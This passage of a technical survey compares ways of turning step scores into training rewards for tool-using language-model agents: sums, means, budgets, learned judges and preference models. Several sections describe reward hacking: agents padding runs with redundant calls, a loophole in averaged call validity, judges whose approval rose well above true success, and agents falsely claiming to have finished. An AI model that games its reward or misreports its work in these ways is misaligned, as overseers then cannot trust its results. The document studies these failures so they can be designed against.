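A step now raises the total only if it scores above $\lambda$. This is the same as moving the scale's zero, which ranked A first only for a narrow range of offsets. At $\lambda = 1$ no step can raise the total, and if the scores are probabilities of correctness, the total is the negative of the expected number of wrong steps. That is a sensible way to compare finished answers, but a poor reward for training by itself, because a run with no steps gets the best possible score.

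With this rule, *Sci-PRM* beat a majority vote among eight candidates by 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points on three scientific benchmarks. The comparison didn't vary $\lambda$, so it doesn't show how much the length penalty contributed. The trajectories in the judge's dataset averaged only about five steps. A penalty that suits runs of that length may be badly wrong for runs of fifty steps, where small errors in $\lambda$ add up.

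Two older remedies come from work on mathematical reasoning. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that models trained on step scores learned to repeat themselves, and proposed Clip and Delta to limit the total reward. Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero, so most steps receive zero and poor ones receive a negative score. Delta rewards the difference between neighboring scores, so the intermediate scores cancel and the total stops growing with length. A recent survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), still lists both as protection against repetition and excessive length.

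Clip prevents an agent from raising its score with filler steps, but good steps can't raise it either. With a threshold of 0.85, refund runs A, B and C score −0.65, −0.75 and −0.55, while stopping immediately would score 0. The agent therefore needs another incentive to act, such as a reward of 1 for completing the refund. That reward raises A to 0.35, while B and C don't earn it and stay below zero.

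A budget is gentler because it makes a certain number of calls free. Abdelaziz and colleagues trained agents on 20 simulated services, including banking, email and shopping, whose state changes as the agent acts. Their reward includes recall of the required steps in a valid order, and they added a penalty because recall encourages needless calls. If the reference solution has $n_{\text{ref}}$ calls and the agent makes $c$, then

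$$B = n_{\text{ref}} + \lceil 0.5\, n_{\text{ref}} \rceil, \qquad \text{penalty} = 0.5 \cdot \frac{\max(0,\; c - B)}{B}$$

A task with four reference calls has a budget of six. The penalty has a weight of 0.15 in the total reward, so each call beyond the sixth lowers the reward by 0.0125, while completing one more of the four required steps raises it by 0.125. On those two terms alone, an extra call increases the expected reward if it has more than a 10% chance of completing a step.

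To test the penalty, Abdelaziz and colleagues retrained a 4-billion-parameter model with different versions of it.

| Version | Multi-turn function calling | Customer service | General tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget with 50% slack | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| Budget with no slack | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |
| No penalty | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |

A budget with no slack did worse than no penalty on two of the three benchmarks, which fits the idea that agents need some spare calls to explore. It is surprising that such a small penalty matters this much, although GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies it when the runs in a group are otherwise equal.

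But the effect may also be partly due to chance. The gap between the two budgets is 6.6 points. The same agent's function-calling score fell by 6.4 points when a different model generated the training data, and Abdelaziz and colleagues describe the results of that change as within noise.

The same reward has a loophole that lets an agent raise its score by repeating valid calls within the budget. One term, weighted 0.5, is the average validity of the agent's calls, and a call to a real tool with the wrong parameters scores about a third. Suppose an agent makes four calls and one has wrong parameters, for an average of 0.83. Repeating a valid call twice uses up the allowance for unpenalized extra calls and raises the average to 0.89, which adds 0.028 to the reward. A separate term rewards the share of calls that use tools from the reference solution, so adding irrelevant calls lowers the total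 reward, but repeating a call to a reference tool does not. The loophole doesn't seem to have led agents to make excessive calls, since the gain is small and the penalty for excess calls shrank toward zero during training in three of the four models.

### Paying only for necessary calls

*Making Every Tool Call Count* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each training question a list of the calls it needs, whereas per-call penalties and budgets limit only how many calls the agent makes. Each entry states what the agent should try to find out, which tool to use and what information to take from the result. A stronger model writes the lists, which the agent never sees, from the agent's own practice runs. It removes unnecessary calls from successful runs and adds what was missing from failed ones.

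For a question with $n$ necessary calls, the reward for the process is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\left(0.7\, H_{\text{info}} + 0.3\, H_{\text{goal}} - 0.3\, M - 0.1\, D\right)$$

$H_{\text{goal}}$ is the number of goals the agent pursued with a suitable call, and $H_{\text{info}}$ is the number of required facts it extracted. $M$ counts calls that match no goal, and $D$ counts repeated calls for the same goal. This is still a sum, but each goal and each fact can earn credit only once. The total can't exceed 1, and any further call lowers it once the agent has everything it needs.

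The penalty for repeats is small enough that a second try can be worthwhile. If a search was aimed at the right goal but failed to find the fact, repeating it subtracts 0.1 and adds 0.7 with probability $p$, so the expected net gain is positive whenever $p$ is above 1/7.

If the three necessary calls in the refund task are reading the policy, finding the account and issuing the refund, A would score 0.97 under this method. Its wrong lookup subtracts only the 0.1 penalty for a repeat, divided by three. B would score 0.33 for reading the policy, assuming the handover isn't a tool call. C would score −0.90 if none of its nine lookups served a necessary goal. The ranking is right without adjusting the scale, because lookups no longer get credit for being harmless.

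Long and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model that can crop images and search the web by image or text. The table compares three rewards, all of which also include credit for the final answer and correct formatting.

| Reward | Calls per question | Accuracy on search questions | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals, facts and penalty for repeats | 1.55 | 59.4% | 69.7% |
| Goals only | 5.36 | 34.6% | 55.5% |
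| Final answer only | 3.11 | 58.0% | 69.6% |

Rewarding the agent for pursuing the right goals, without checking that it used what it found, seriously hurt its performance. Late in training, the process reward rose while the agent's answers got worse. For example, when asked when a game would come out on a particular console, the agent trained on goals alone found the date with its first search and then searched eight more times. The agent trained on the full reward answered after one search.

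The full reward halved the number of calls compared with rewarding only the answer, but overall accuracy was practically the same. The comparison is loose because the answer-only model trained on about half as many questions. The best evidence for the penalty on repeats is that 13.5% of calls were redundant without it, against 1.0% with it. When the turn limit was raised from 5 to 20, the fully trained agent still made about 1.55 calls per question, whereas an agent trained on recall alone would probably use the extra turns.

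The method depends on the lists being right. An agent that finds the answer by a route the list doesn't include can lose 0.3 for each call along the way, before division by $n$. This is a minor problem for questions that need one or two facts, but the necessary calls are much harder to list in advance for a long task with many valid solutions, such as repairing a large program.

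## Learned aggregation

A fixed rule uses only the step scores, so it can't treat a 0.2 for a wrong lookup differently from a 0.2 for a payment to the wrong person, or discount an error that the agent later repaired. A rule fitted to finished runs with known outcomes might learn these distinctions. Some fitted rules learn only how much each step should count. At the other extreme, a language model reads the whole run and judges it.

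### A mean with learned weights

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, keep the mean but let a small model set the weights. Their method, SWIFT, uses the hidden states of the model that wrote the solution, meaning the numbers it computes internally for each token. One linear layer turns the hidden state $x_t$ into a local reward $r_t$ and a gate $g_t$ between 0 and 1:

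$$\begin{pmatrix} \tilde{g}_t \\ r_t \end{pmatrix} = W x_t + b, \qquad g_t = \sigma(\tilde{g}_t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\tilde{g}_t}}, \qquad R = \frac{\sum_t g_t r_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

The predicted chance of a correct answer is $\sigma(R)$. Training compares this prediction with whether the final answer was correct, so nobody has to label steps.

SWIFT applies the formula to tokens, but it works the same way for steps. Suppose an agent pays the wrong customer:

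| Step | Local reward $r_t$ | Gate $g_t$ | $g_t r_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the refund policy | +1.0 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Refunds the wrong customer | −2.0 | 0.9 | −1.8 |
| Sends a polite confirmation | +1.0 | 0.1 | +0.1 |

The plain mean of the local rewards is 0, which predicts a 50% chance of success. The gated mean is −1.5/1.2 = −1.25, which predicts 22%. But padding can still dilute the mistake. Ten more polite messages with the same gate and reward would raise the prediction to 44%. If the learned gate for such messages were 0.01 instead of 0.1, they would raise it only to 25%.

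A hidden state depends on all the earlier text but none of the later text, so the gate can use only earlier context. The gate on trajectory A's wrong lookup would be the same whether or not the agent later found the right account, so any credit for recovering has to come from a large gate on the repair.

SWIFT has at most 300,000 parameters. On competition mathematics, its best-of-N choices averaged 57.5% accuracy across three models and three values of N, compared with 52.9% for the best of the much larger reward models tested. This is better evidence for using hidden states than for the gate, because in a preliminary test, Guo and colleagues averaged the hidden states with equal weights and a linear classifier still classified solutions as right or wrong with about 80% accuracy.

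Han, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LatentSift*, adapt the gated mean to software agents. They average the hidden states within each piece of reasoning and each tool call, leave out the tool results, and learn a gate for each piece. They combine the resulting score with a second score, which measures whether a run's hidden states lie closer to those of past successes or past failures. The second score weights each step in proportion to its position in the run, so later steps count more. The filter keeps 8 of 16 candidates, and software tests and a language-model verifier choose among those.

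The table shows the share of 500 software issues that the final choice resolved, with different rules for the first filter.

| First filter | DeepSWE agent | R2E-Gym agent |
|---|---|---|
| LatentSift | 60.06% | 47.73% |
| LatentSift with equal step weights in the second score | 59.66% | 46.36% |
| Fewest steps | 58.39% | 47.60% |
| Fewest tokens | 57.24% | 45.65% |

Giving later steps more weight raised the number of solved issues by two with one agent and about seven with the other. But a person chose those weights, and both versions used the learned gate, so this comparison doesn't test the gate. LatentSift's clearer benefit is cutting verification tokens by at least half while matching or beating the verifier that normally accompanies each agent. Keeping the runs with the fewest steps did almost as well with the R2E-Gym agent.

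### Outcome labels for every step

In *TrajSelector*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) take the ordinary mean of the step scores and learn the scores rather than the aggregation rule. They train a 0.6-billion-parameter model to score each step from the hidden states of the 8-billion-parameter model that wrote the solution. They label every step "right" or "wrong" according to whether the whole solution is correct.

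Many of these labels must be false, so the scorer has a third class, a buffer for doubtful steps. If it gives a step probabilities $p_r$, $p_w$ and $p_b$ for right, wrong and buffer, the training loss for that step is

$$\ell_t = \begin{cases} -\log(p_r + p_b) & \text{if the final answer is correct} \\ -\log(p_w + p_b) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Each step's score is $p_r$, and a solution's score is the mean of its step scores. The loss averages the errors on individual steps and doesn't use the solution's score. The formula would let the scorer reach a perfect loss by putting every step in the buffer, although training evidently didn't produce that result.

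TrajSelector picked a correct answer for 137 of 260 competition problems when given 32 candidates for each. A majority vote got 124, and the best existing step judge got 127. With 16 candidates, the figures were 130, 122 and 122. TrajSelector had the advantage of training on solutions from the model it later judged.

This labeling would be harder to use for long agent runs. If an agent takes 49 good steps and then pays the wrong customer, 49 of the 50 labels are false, and the buffer has to absorb nearly every label in the run.

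### Seven judgments and a small regressor

SeekJudge, the judge of screen-operating agents by Wan and colleagues, uses language models to examine the run and learns only how to turn their ratings into one number. The models first write a short text log of what each step clicked and what changed on the screen. A language model reads the log and can request details from single screenshots, for up to eight rounds. It then rates the run from 0 to 100 on seven dimensions:

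- goal infeasibility, or how likely it is that the task was impossible in that environment
- goal ambiguity, or how vague the instruction was
- exploration degree, or how well the amount of exploration suited the task
- path redundancy, or how many steps were unnecessary
- positive evidence reliability, or how good the evidence of success is
- negative evidence reliability, or how good the evidence of failure is
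- completion progress, or how much of the goal the agent achieved correctly

A gradient-boosted regressor turns these ratings into a trajectory score. It adds up 200 small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The trees are two levels deep, so the effect of one rating can depend on another. For example, the regressor could learn to give completion progress less weight when there is good evidence of failure. Monotone constraints ensure that improving any rating never lowers the score.

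For reinforcement learning, Wan and colleagues drop the ratings for goal infeasibility and goal ambiguity, because these describe the task and GRPO only compares runs of the same task. They fit the five-input version to about 1,000 runs of the untrained agent, using the benchmark's checks as labels, and then freeze it.

SeekJudge's nine step classes have these scores:

| Step score | Kind of step |
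|---|---|
| +0.15 | Completes part of the goal |
| +0.10 | Makes a correct choice that takes more than matching text |
| +0.05 | Reverses an earlier wrong action |
| 0 | Any other step on the right path |
| −0.05 | Takes a detour, ignores a visible warning, or repeats an action pointlessly |
| −0.15 | Makes an error that later steps rely on or that spoils the result, or falsely claims to have finished |

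The reward for run $i$, which has $N_i$ steps, is the learned trajectory score plus twice the mean step score:

$$R_i = S_i^{\text{traj}} + \frac{2}{N_i}\sum_{k=1}^{N_i} s_{i,k}$$

For trajectory A, the step scores could be 0, −0.05, +0.05, +0.15 and 0, which adds 0.06 to the reward. If C's nine lookups count as detours and the agent falsely claims to have finished, the step term subtracts 0.12. Harmless lookups no longer add to the reward. Ordinary steps that score 0 can still pull a negative average toward zero, but the gain is small because the step term changes the reward by at most 0.3 in either direction.

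### SeekJudge as a training reward

Wan and colleagues trained two agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop software. They trained separate versions for the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress and operating-system tasks, using 12 to 24 training tasks for each. The alternative rewards were OSWorld's rule-based checks and two other model-based judges that return only pass or fail. The table gives average success on the test tasks.

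| Training reward | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checks | 22.9% | 30.2% |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 25.6% |
| SeekJudge | 28.0% | 31.6% |

SeekJudge beat the rule-based reward by 3.3 percentage points on average, with a standard error of 1.15, though the gain was 5.1 points for UI-TARS and only 1.5 for Qwen. The average gain is impressive because the same rules measured success on the test tasks, which should favor agents trained with the rule-based reward. Those agents did score higher on the training tasks, so they may have overfitted to them.

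To find out which parts of the reward mattered, Wan and colleagues trained UI-TARS on Impress with simpler versions.

| Reward | Test success |
|---|---|
| Rule-based checks, pass or fail | 30.43% |
| SeekJudge, pass or fail | 35.94% |
| SeekJudge, continuous trajectory score | 33.62% |
| SeekJudge, continuous score plus mean step score | 38.84% |

Adding the step term raised success by 5.2 points. Repeated runs varied by about 2 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 2.8. The step term probably helped, but results from one agent in one program aren't enough to be sure. The 2.3-point drop from the pass-or-fail reward to the continuous one could easily be chance. The largest single gain came from replacing the rules with SeekJudge's pass-or-fail verdict, and it didn't depend on the finer scores.

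In the standard version, the step scores matter only through their mean. Wan and colleagues also tried adding each step's own score to its reward:

$$R_{i,k} = R_i + 2\,s_{i,k}$$

They then compared every step with all the steps in the group. The table shows how this changed test success, in percentage points.

| Agent | Chrome | Impress | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | −1.7 | +1.5 | −10.0 |
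| Qwen3-VL-8B | −4.9 | −4.6 | +10.3 |

Average success fell by 3.4 points for UI-TARS and barely changed for Qwen. Noise in the step labels may be one reason, since averaging cancels some of the judge's errors, while the per-step version trains on each one.

### Weighted rubrics for finished runs

*SWE-TRACE* needs no step scores at all. For each software issue, a language model writes a rubric that covers, for example, which files the agent should change, what kind of edit it should make, whether it avoids useless repeated tests, and how many steps it should need. A judge reads the finished run and gives criterion $k$ a mark $q_k$ between 0 and 1. With weights $w_k$, the score is

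$$S(\tau) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, q_k(\tau)$$

This is a sum over criteria, so extra steps add no terms. The judge can also give full marks to a run that went wrong and recovered, if the criteria allow it.

For each preference pair, the loss pushes the score of the better run $\tau^+$ above that of the worse run $\tau^-$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(S(\tau^+) - S(\tau^-)\big)$$

Some pairs consist of a run that passes the tests and one that fails. In others, both runs are plausible, and a language model chooses between them based on process. A judge trained on this second kind of pair can learn that model's idiosyncratic preferences along with good practice.

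To keep the rubric from outweighing the tests, the reward leaves a gap between passing and failing runs:

$$R(\tau) = \begin{cases} \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,S(\tau) & \text{if the tests pass} \\ (1-\gamma)\,S(\tau) & \text{if they fail} \end{cases} \qquad \tfrac12 < \gamma < 1$$

With $\gamma = 0.7$, failing runs score at most 0.3 and passing runs at least 0.7, so passing runs always outscore failing ones. This helps only in groups that contain both. If every run in a group fails, rubric scores alone determine which failures GRPO reinforces, and its division by the standard deviation cancels the factor $1-\gamma$ that would otherwise weaken their effect.

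A rubric that names the expected files can also penalize a valid fix in a different file. *SWE-TRACE* also uses the same judge to choose actions during a run. This avoids finishing bad runs, but the judge was trained on comparisons of finished runs, so its scores for partial ones may be less reliable.

### Judges that read the whole trajectory

A language model can also read the complete run and decide what matters. In principle it can notice that an error was repaired, or that a payment came before the identity check. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested such judges on Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark of 1,171 pairs of tool-using runs in which the judge has to pick the better run of each pair. The pairs cover complex planning, recovery from errors, refusing unsafe requests, and tasks where the available tools don't help.

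The best judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged 69.96%, compared with 50% for guessing. A 70-billion-parameter reward model that scores each run separately came close, at 69.21%. No judge was best at everything; GPT-5 led on unsafe requests with 84.8% but scored only 45.8% on the hard planning tasks with several user turns. Most of the general language models tested date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

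Accuracy fell sharply when the input exceeded 32,000 tokens, and several judges did worse than chance. The longest single run has under 30,000 tokens, so few pairs are that long and the size of the drop is uncertain. Judges that read two runs side by side declined more steeply than those that scored one at a time, which makes sense because they had about twice as much to read.

Some of the judges' mistakes would encourage bad habits if an agent trained on their verdicts:

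- They often preferred runs with unnecessary tool calls to direct answers.
- They gave credit for retrying after an error, even when the agent repeated exactly the call that had failed.
- After the user changed the request, weaker judges often preferred a run that completed the original plan.
- They often overlooked a safety violation at the end of a run if the earlier turns had gone well.

The last mistake resembles a weakness of the mean, which lets good steps offset a bad one. A learned judge can therefore have the same weakness as a fixed rule without containing that rule.

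Wan and colleagues found that irrelevant steps can also distract a judge. They took 123 runs in which a single screenshot was enough to decide whether the agent had succeeded, and always showed CUAJudge that screenshot. Adding other screenshots from the same run lowered F1 from 68 to 61. Precision fell from 56% to 45% while recall rose slightly, so the judge approved more failed runs. Meaningless images of the same size didn't have this effect, which suggests that the competing content caused the drop. An agent could therefore benefit from padding even when no rule adds up or averages its step scores.

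### What learning adds to a fixed mean

*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of learned and equal weights for tool-using agents. Its model, Precog-RM, converts each action and tool result into a vector. A small transformer then adjusts each vector according to the others, and the model averages the adjusted vectors. To score a new run, the model compares the run's average with the averages of a few known successes and failures on the same task.

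The table shows results on new customer-service tasks. AUROC is the probability that a successful run scores higher than a failed one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Transformer, then equal weights | 0.906 |
| Transformer, then learned weights | 0.901 |
| Transformer with step positions | 0.814 |
| The same, with the steps shuffled at test time | 0.811 |
| Equal weights without the transformer | 0.803 |

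Removing the transformer, which supplies context, lowered AUROC by 0.10, a large difference. Learned weights made no difference, possibly because the transformer can already make an important step's vector stand out before the averaging. Adding information about order made the results worse, and the model hardly used it, since shuffling the steps changed almost nothing.

These figures come from one training run per version. In a separate comparison on function-calling tasks with GPT-5-mini, a simple classifier that used pairs of neighboring steps reached 0.948, while Precog-RM reached 0.873. So the order of steps can matter, but a model given that information doesn't necessarily learn to use it. For an agent that must verify a customer's identity before paying, checking the order explicitly would be safer.

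### Shortcuts, unfamiliar runs and exploitation

A learned rule can use length as a shortcut. Agents that get stuck tend to take more steps, so a scorer trained on outcomes can do well by preferring short runs, as simple length filters did in Han and colleagues' comparison. This preference is useful for choosing among finished runs, but as a training reward it could teach an agent to give up early.

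Monotone constraints keep the regressor from learning some spurious patterns. If a few successful runs in the training data happened to contain many redundant steps, an unconstrained regressor might learn to reward redundancy, but SeekJudge's can't. The constraints only govern how the ratings combine, so they can't correct the ratings if the language model rates a bad run well. They also still allow the regressor to penalize redundancy too heavily.

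A learned rule can also fail on runs unlike its training data. Precog-RM, which was trained on customer-service runs, transferred well to customer-service runs by other agents, with an AUROC of 0.886. On other benchmarks, training lowered the network's AUROC from 0.740 to 0.687.

SeekJudge's regressor can memorize far less because it has only seven inputs. Wan and colleagues originally fitted it to the same three benchmarks they reported results on, so they checked it with held-out fits. The table gives F1 on whole trajectories.

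| Data used to fit the regressor | AgentRewardBench | CUAStepBench | OmniGUIRewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three benchmarks | 76.6 | 74.2 | 85.1 |
| All three, but never the run being scored | 75.9 | 75.8 | 84.6 |
| AgentRewardBench only | 76.7 | 70.1 | 83.8 |

Holding the scored runs out of the fitting data made little difference. Fitting on a single benchmark lowered results on the others by at most 4.1 points. The regressor also worked as a reward when it was fitted without any runs from the training environments. UI-TARS reached 36.5% on Impress with the regressor fitted to the three benchmarks, 38.8% with the one fitted to its own early runs, and 30.4% with the rule-based reward.

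Wan and colleagues measured what happens once an agent starts optimizing the score, which fit on held-out data doesn't show. They recorded how often each judge and OSWorld's rules approved the same training runs of the Qwen agent. The table shows the change in these approval rates over 75 training steps, in percentage points.

| Training reward | Rise in the judge's approval | Rise in success by the rules | Difference |
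|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

Most of the improvement measured by CUAJudge did not appear in the rule-based checks. With SeekJudge, the gap between the judge's scores and the rule-based scores was much smaller, but it still grew. Mistakes in the rules may explain some of the gap. On another benchmark, rule-based checks and a different judge disagreed on 71 runs, and a person who didn't know which verdict was which agreed with the judge on 48 of them. Training also lasted only 75 steps, which may be too few for the worst problems to appear. In the PURE experiments with step scores alone, reward hacking began only at about step 270.

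The natural response is to refit the rule on the agent's new runs, and Choudhury retrains the judge in every round for this reason. Wan and colleagues refitted theirs to the agent once, before training. Continued refitting requires a steady supply of verified outcomes, which a learned judge is often meant to replace.

Gill and colleagues' judge, Precog-RM, can keep up with a changing agent without retraining, because its reference examples can come from the agent's own recently completed runs. During GRPO training on retail customer service, Precog-RM stopped a run early when its confidence in the predicted result was high, and its prediction served as the reward. The untrained agent succeeded on 20.8% of the test tasks, and ordinary GRPO raised this to 35.0%.

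With a strict confidence threshold of 0.8, and 4 of every 16 runs always allowed to finish, the agent reached 35.6% success and training took 10% less computation. With a looser threshold of 0.7, starting examples from a different model and no runs guaranteed to finish, training took 63% less computation, but the agent reached only 28.3% success. The prediction errors reduced what the agent learned by almost half.

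## From trajectory scores to preferences

Ranking the refund runs by mean score or by summed score gives the same three preference pairs: C over A, C over B, and A over B. But C leads A by only 0.035 on the mean, compared with 4.15 on the sum.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns a gap between two scores into the probability that one trajectory would win a comparison:

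$$P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j) = \frac{e^{S_i}}{e^{S_i} + e^{S_j}} = \sigma(S_i - S_j)$$

Equal scores give a preference probability of 0.5. C beats A with probability 0.98 under the sum and 0.51 under the mean, so the aggregation rule sets the strength of a preference as well as its direction.

| Rule | A preferred to B | A preferred to C |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Mean | 0.54 | 0.49 |
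| Sum | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Last score | 0.57 | 0.65 |

The minimum, mean and last score all lie between 0 and 1, so the gap between two runs can't exceed 1 and the preference probability can't exceed 0.73, even for a perfect run against a terrible one. The sum has no such limit, and each additional harmless lookup scored 0.85 multiplies the odds in C's favor by about 2.3.

A designer can correct the scale by multiplying the gap by a constant fitted to real judgments. With a constant of 10, the mean gives a probability of 0.83 that A is preferred to B and 0.59 that C is preferred to A. For products, it is best to use their logarithms in the formula, because the odds then equal the ratio of the two products. This gives a probability of 0.62 that B is preferred to A.

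*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the formula in reverse, inferring rewards from preferences. People compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. A neural network then learned to assign a reward to each moment so that the clips' total rewards predicted people's choices. Because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious, the team assumed that 10% of answers were random. Under that assumption, the probability of 0.98 obtained from the sum falls to 0.94, and the probability can't exceed 0.95 however large the gap between totals.

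### Margins and ties

The 0.035 gap between A's mean and C's may be noise. If step scores vary randomly by about 0.1, the difference between the means has a standard error of about 0.055. A minimum margin of 0.05 would discard this pair and keep the other two. A margin wouldn't help with the sum, because C's lead there comes from its length. The same noise gives the difference between the sums a standard error of about 0.4, and C leads by ten times that.

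Discarding close pairs is common. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites Llama 3, whose developers dropped pairs of similar responses, and Qwen2, whose developers paired only the best response with the worst. Christiano and colleagues instead kept ties, counting each as half a win for each side, and dropped only the pairs that people couldn't compare.

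*FinTrace* (2026) filters more strictly. To build training data for agents that answer financial questions, it uses a language model to compare each of the agent's runs with a reference run, presented in random order. It then removes ties and every case where the agent's run was better. This keeps the data clean, but the agent can't learn from runs that improved on the reference.

Another option is to give ties a probability of their own. The Rao-Kupper model assumes that a judge can't perceive gaps below some threshold $\alpha$:

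$$P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j) = \sigma(S_i - S_j - \alpha)$$

The remaining probability, after both possible wins, is the probability of a tie. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha = \log 3$, so that two equal candidates tie half the time. Comparing C with A by mean score then gives a tie with probability 0.50, a win for C with 0.26 and a win for A with 0.24. By sum, C still wins with probability 0.95. In their experiments on translation and summarization, adding near-ties to ordinary DPO as if they were clear wins made the model worse. Labeling them as ties avoided this decline, so a designer who has already collected near-ties can keep them.

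### Better outcomes or better decisions

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people tend to prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people often judge the decisions instead. In one of their examples, a car is speeding toward a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first car has the higher return because it has lost no reward so far, but few people would prefer its driving.

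Their alternative is regret, the amount by which each action falls short of the best available one:

$$\text{regret}(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[V^*(h_t) - Q^*(h_t, a_t)\right] = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} A^*(h_t, a_t)$$

The stars denote values under the best possible policy from that point on. The preference probability is $\sigma$ of the difference in regret, with the lower-regret trajectory favored.

The two accounts differ when luck affects a tool result. Suppose two customers share a name and only one was charged twice. One agent picks a customer at random, issues the refund and happens to be right. Another asks for the order number, finds the right customer and makes a correct refund call, but the payment service is down and the run ends without a refund. Say a correct refund is worth 1, guessing works half the time and asking for the order number works 95% of the time.

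| Run | Return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky guess | 1 | 0.45 |
| Careful, but the service was down | 0 | 0 |

By return, the lucky guess wins with probability 0.73. By regret, the careful run wins with probability 0.61.

Luck of this kind partly averages out over many runs, since guessing also produces many failures. But Knox and colleagues show that even unlimited pairs may not be enough if they record only which outcome is better. In their example, a safe action earns 0, while a risky one has equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. Winning is better than playing safe, and playing safe is better than losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking on average only if the prize is 11. A reward model can tell these cases apart only if its training data records how strong the preferences are or compares decisions instead of outcomes.

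To see which account fits people better, Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people who watched a delivery van drive around a grid. The prediction error (cross-entropy, where lower is better) was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for return and 0.69 for guessing. This is decent evidence that people consider where a clip starts and ends, as well as the rewards within it. The experiment couldn't test how people treat luck, because nothing in the game happened by chance. The team suspects that people can judge by either regret or return, depending on their training and the interface.

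For complete runs of one task in a simulator without randomness, the two accounts predict the same preferences. The choice between them matters for live tools and for partial runs. Neither account justifies adding up C's step scores. Doing so treats a judge's 0.85 as a reward, but a harmless lookup is worth nothing to the shop and can't reduce regret below zero.

Preferences between clips of equal length also can't determine the reward's zero point, because adding a constant to every step's reward shifts both totals equally. But if runs can end early, that constant can completely change the best policy. Summing the rewards can encourage the agent to add unnecessary steps if the constant is too high, or to quit early if it is too low.

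Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid this problem by training the policy on preferences directly, without a reward model. They work in a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied, where the best policy satisfies

$$A^*(h_t, a_t) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a_t \mid h_t)$$

with $\alpha$ here setting how much variety is worth. They replace the advantages in the regret formula with the policy's own log-probabilities and then fit the policy to the preferences. No constant can slip in, because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1. On simulated robot tasks, the method matched earlier approaches based on reinforcement learning and ran 1.6 times as fast. Hejna and colleagues didn't test it on language agents.

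### DPO on whole trajectories

DPO has a similar form, but it measures each log-probability against a frozen reference model, usually the policy before this stage of training. For a better trajectory $\tau^+$ and a worse one $\tau^-$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(d), \qquad d = \beta \sum_{t \in \tau^+} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)} - \beta \sum_{t \in \tau^-} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

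where $\beta$ controls how far the policy may move from the reference. Tool results drop out because neither model writes them.

*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) gives the gradient for pairs about tool use. It has a single factor, $\beta(1-\sigma(d))$, for the whole pair, so training raises the log-probability of every action in the better trajectory and lowers that of every action in the worse one. When the pair correctly prefers A over B, training discourages B's handover but also its reading of the refund policy, and it encourages A's wrong lookup. If the designer ranks the runs by their minimum step score, the pair prefers B over A, and training discourages both the refund and the step that found the right account.

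Two things reduce the penalty on good actions in losing runs. If both runs begin with the same steps, the terms for those steps cancel, so training penalizes good actions only after the runs diverge. Across many pairs, a routine good step such as reading the policy should also appear about as often in winning runs as in losing ones, so its effects should roughly cancel. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026), which uses DPO on whole trajectories, still describes the result as coarse supervision.

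Training also doesn't guarantee that the better run becomes more likely. The loss depends only on the gap $d$, and *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows that lowering the probability of the rejected response can be enough to reach the optimum. An agent could therefore learn to avoid B without becoming more likely to produce A.

Ordinary DPO ignores the strength of a preference too. If C truly beats A with probability $p$, the ideal policy multiplies C's odds relative to A by $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$. With the Bradley-Terry probabilities, this factor is

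$$e^{(S_C - S_A)/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, it is about 1.4 for the mean and about $10^{18}$ for the sum. But a dataset that only lists C as the winner treats the result as certain in both cases, so no finite gap minimizes the loss. Drawing each label at random from the Bradley-Terry probability would preserve the strength of the preference, so C would win only 51 of every 100 labels under the mean.

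### Holding the history fixed

Narrower pairs put the blame on fewer actions by giving both sides the same history.

| What the pair compares | What both sides share |
|---|---|
| Whole trajectories | The task |
| Everything from one step onward | The task and the history before that step |
| Segments of a few steps | The task, the history and the number of steps |
| Single actions | The task and the history |

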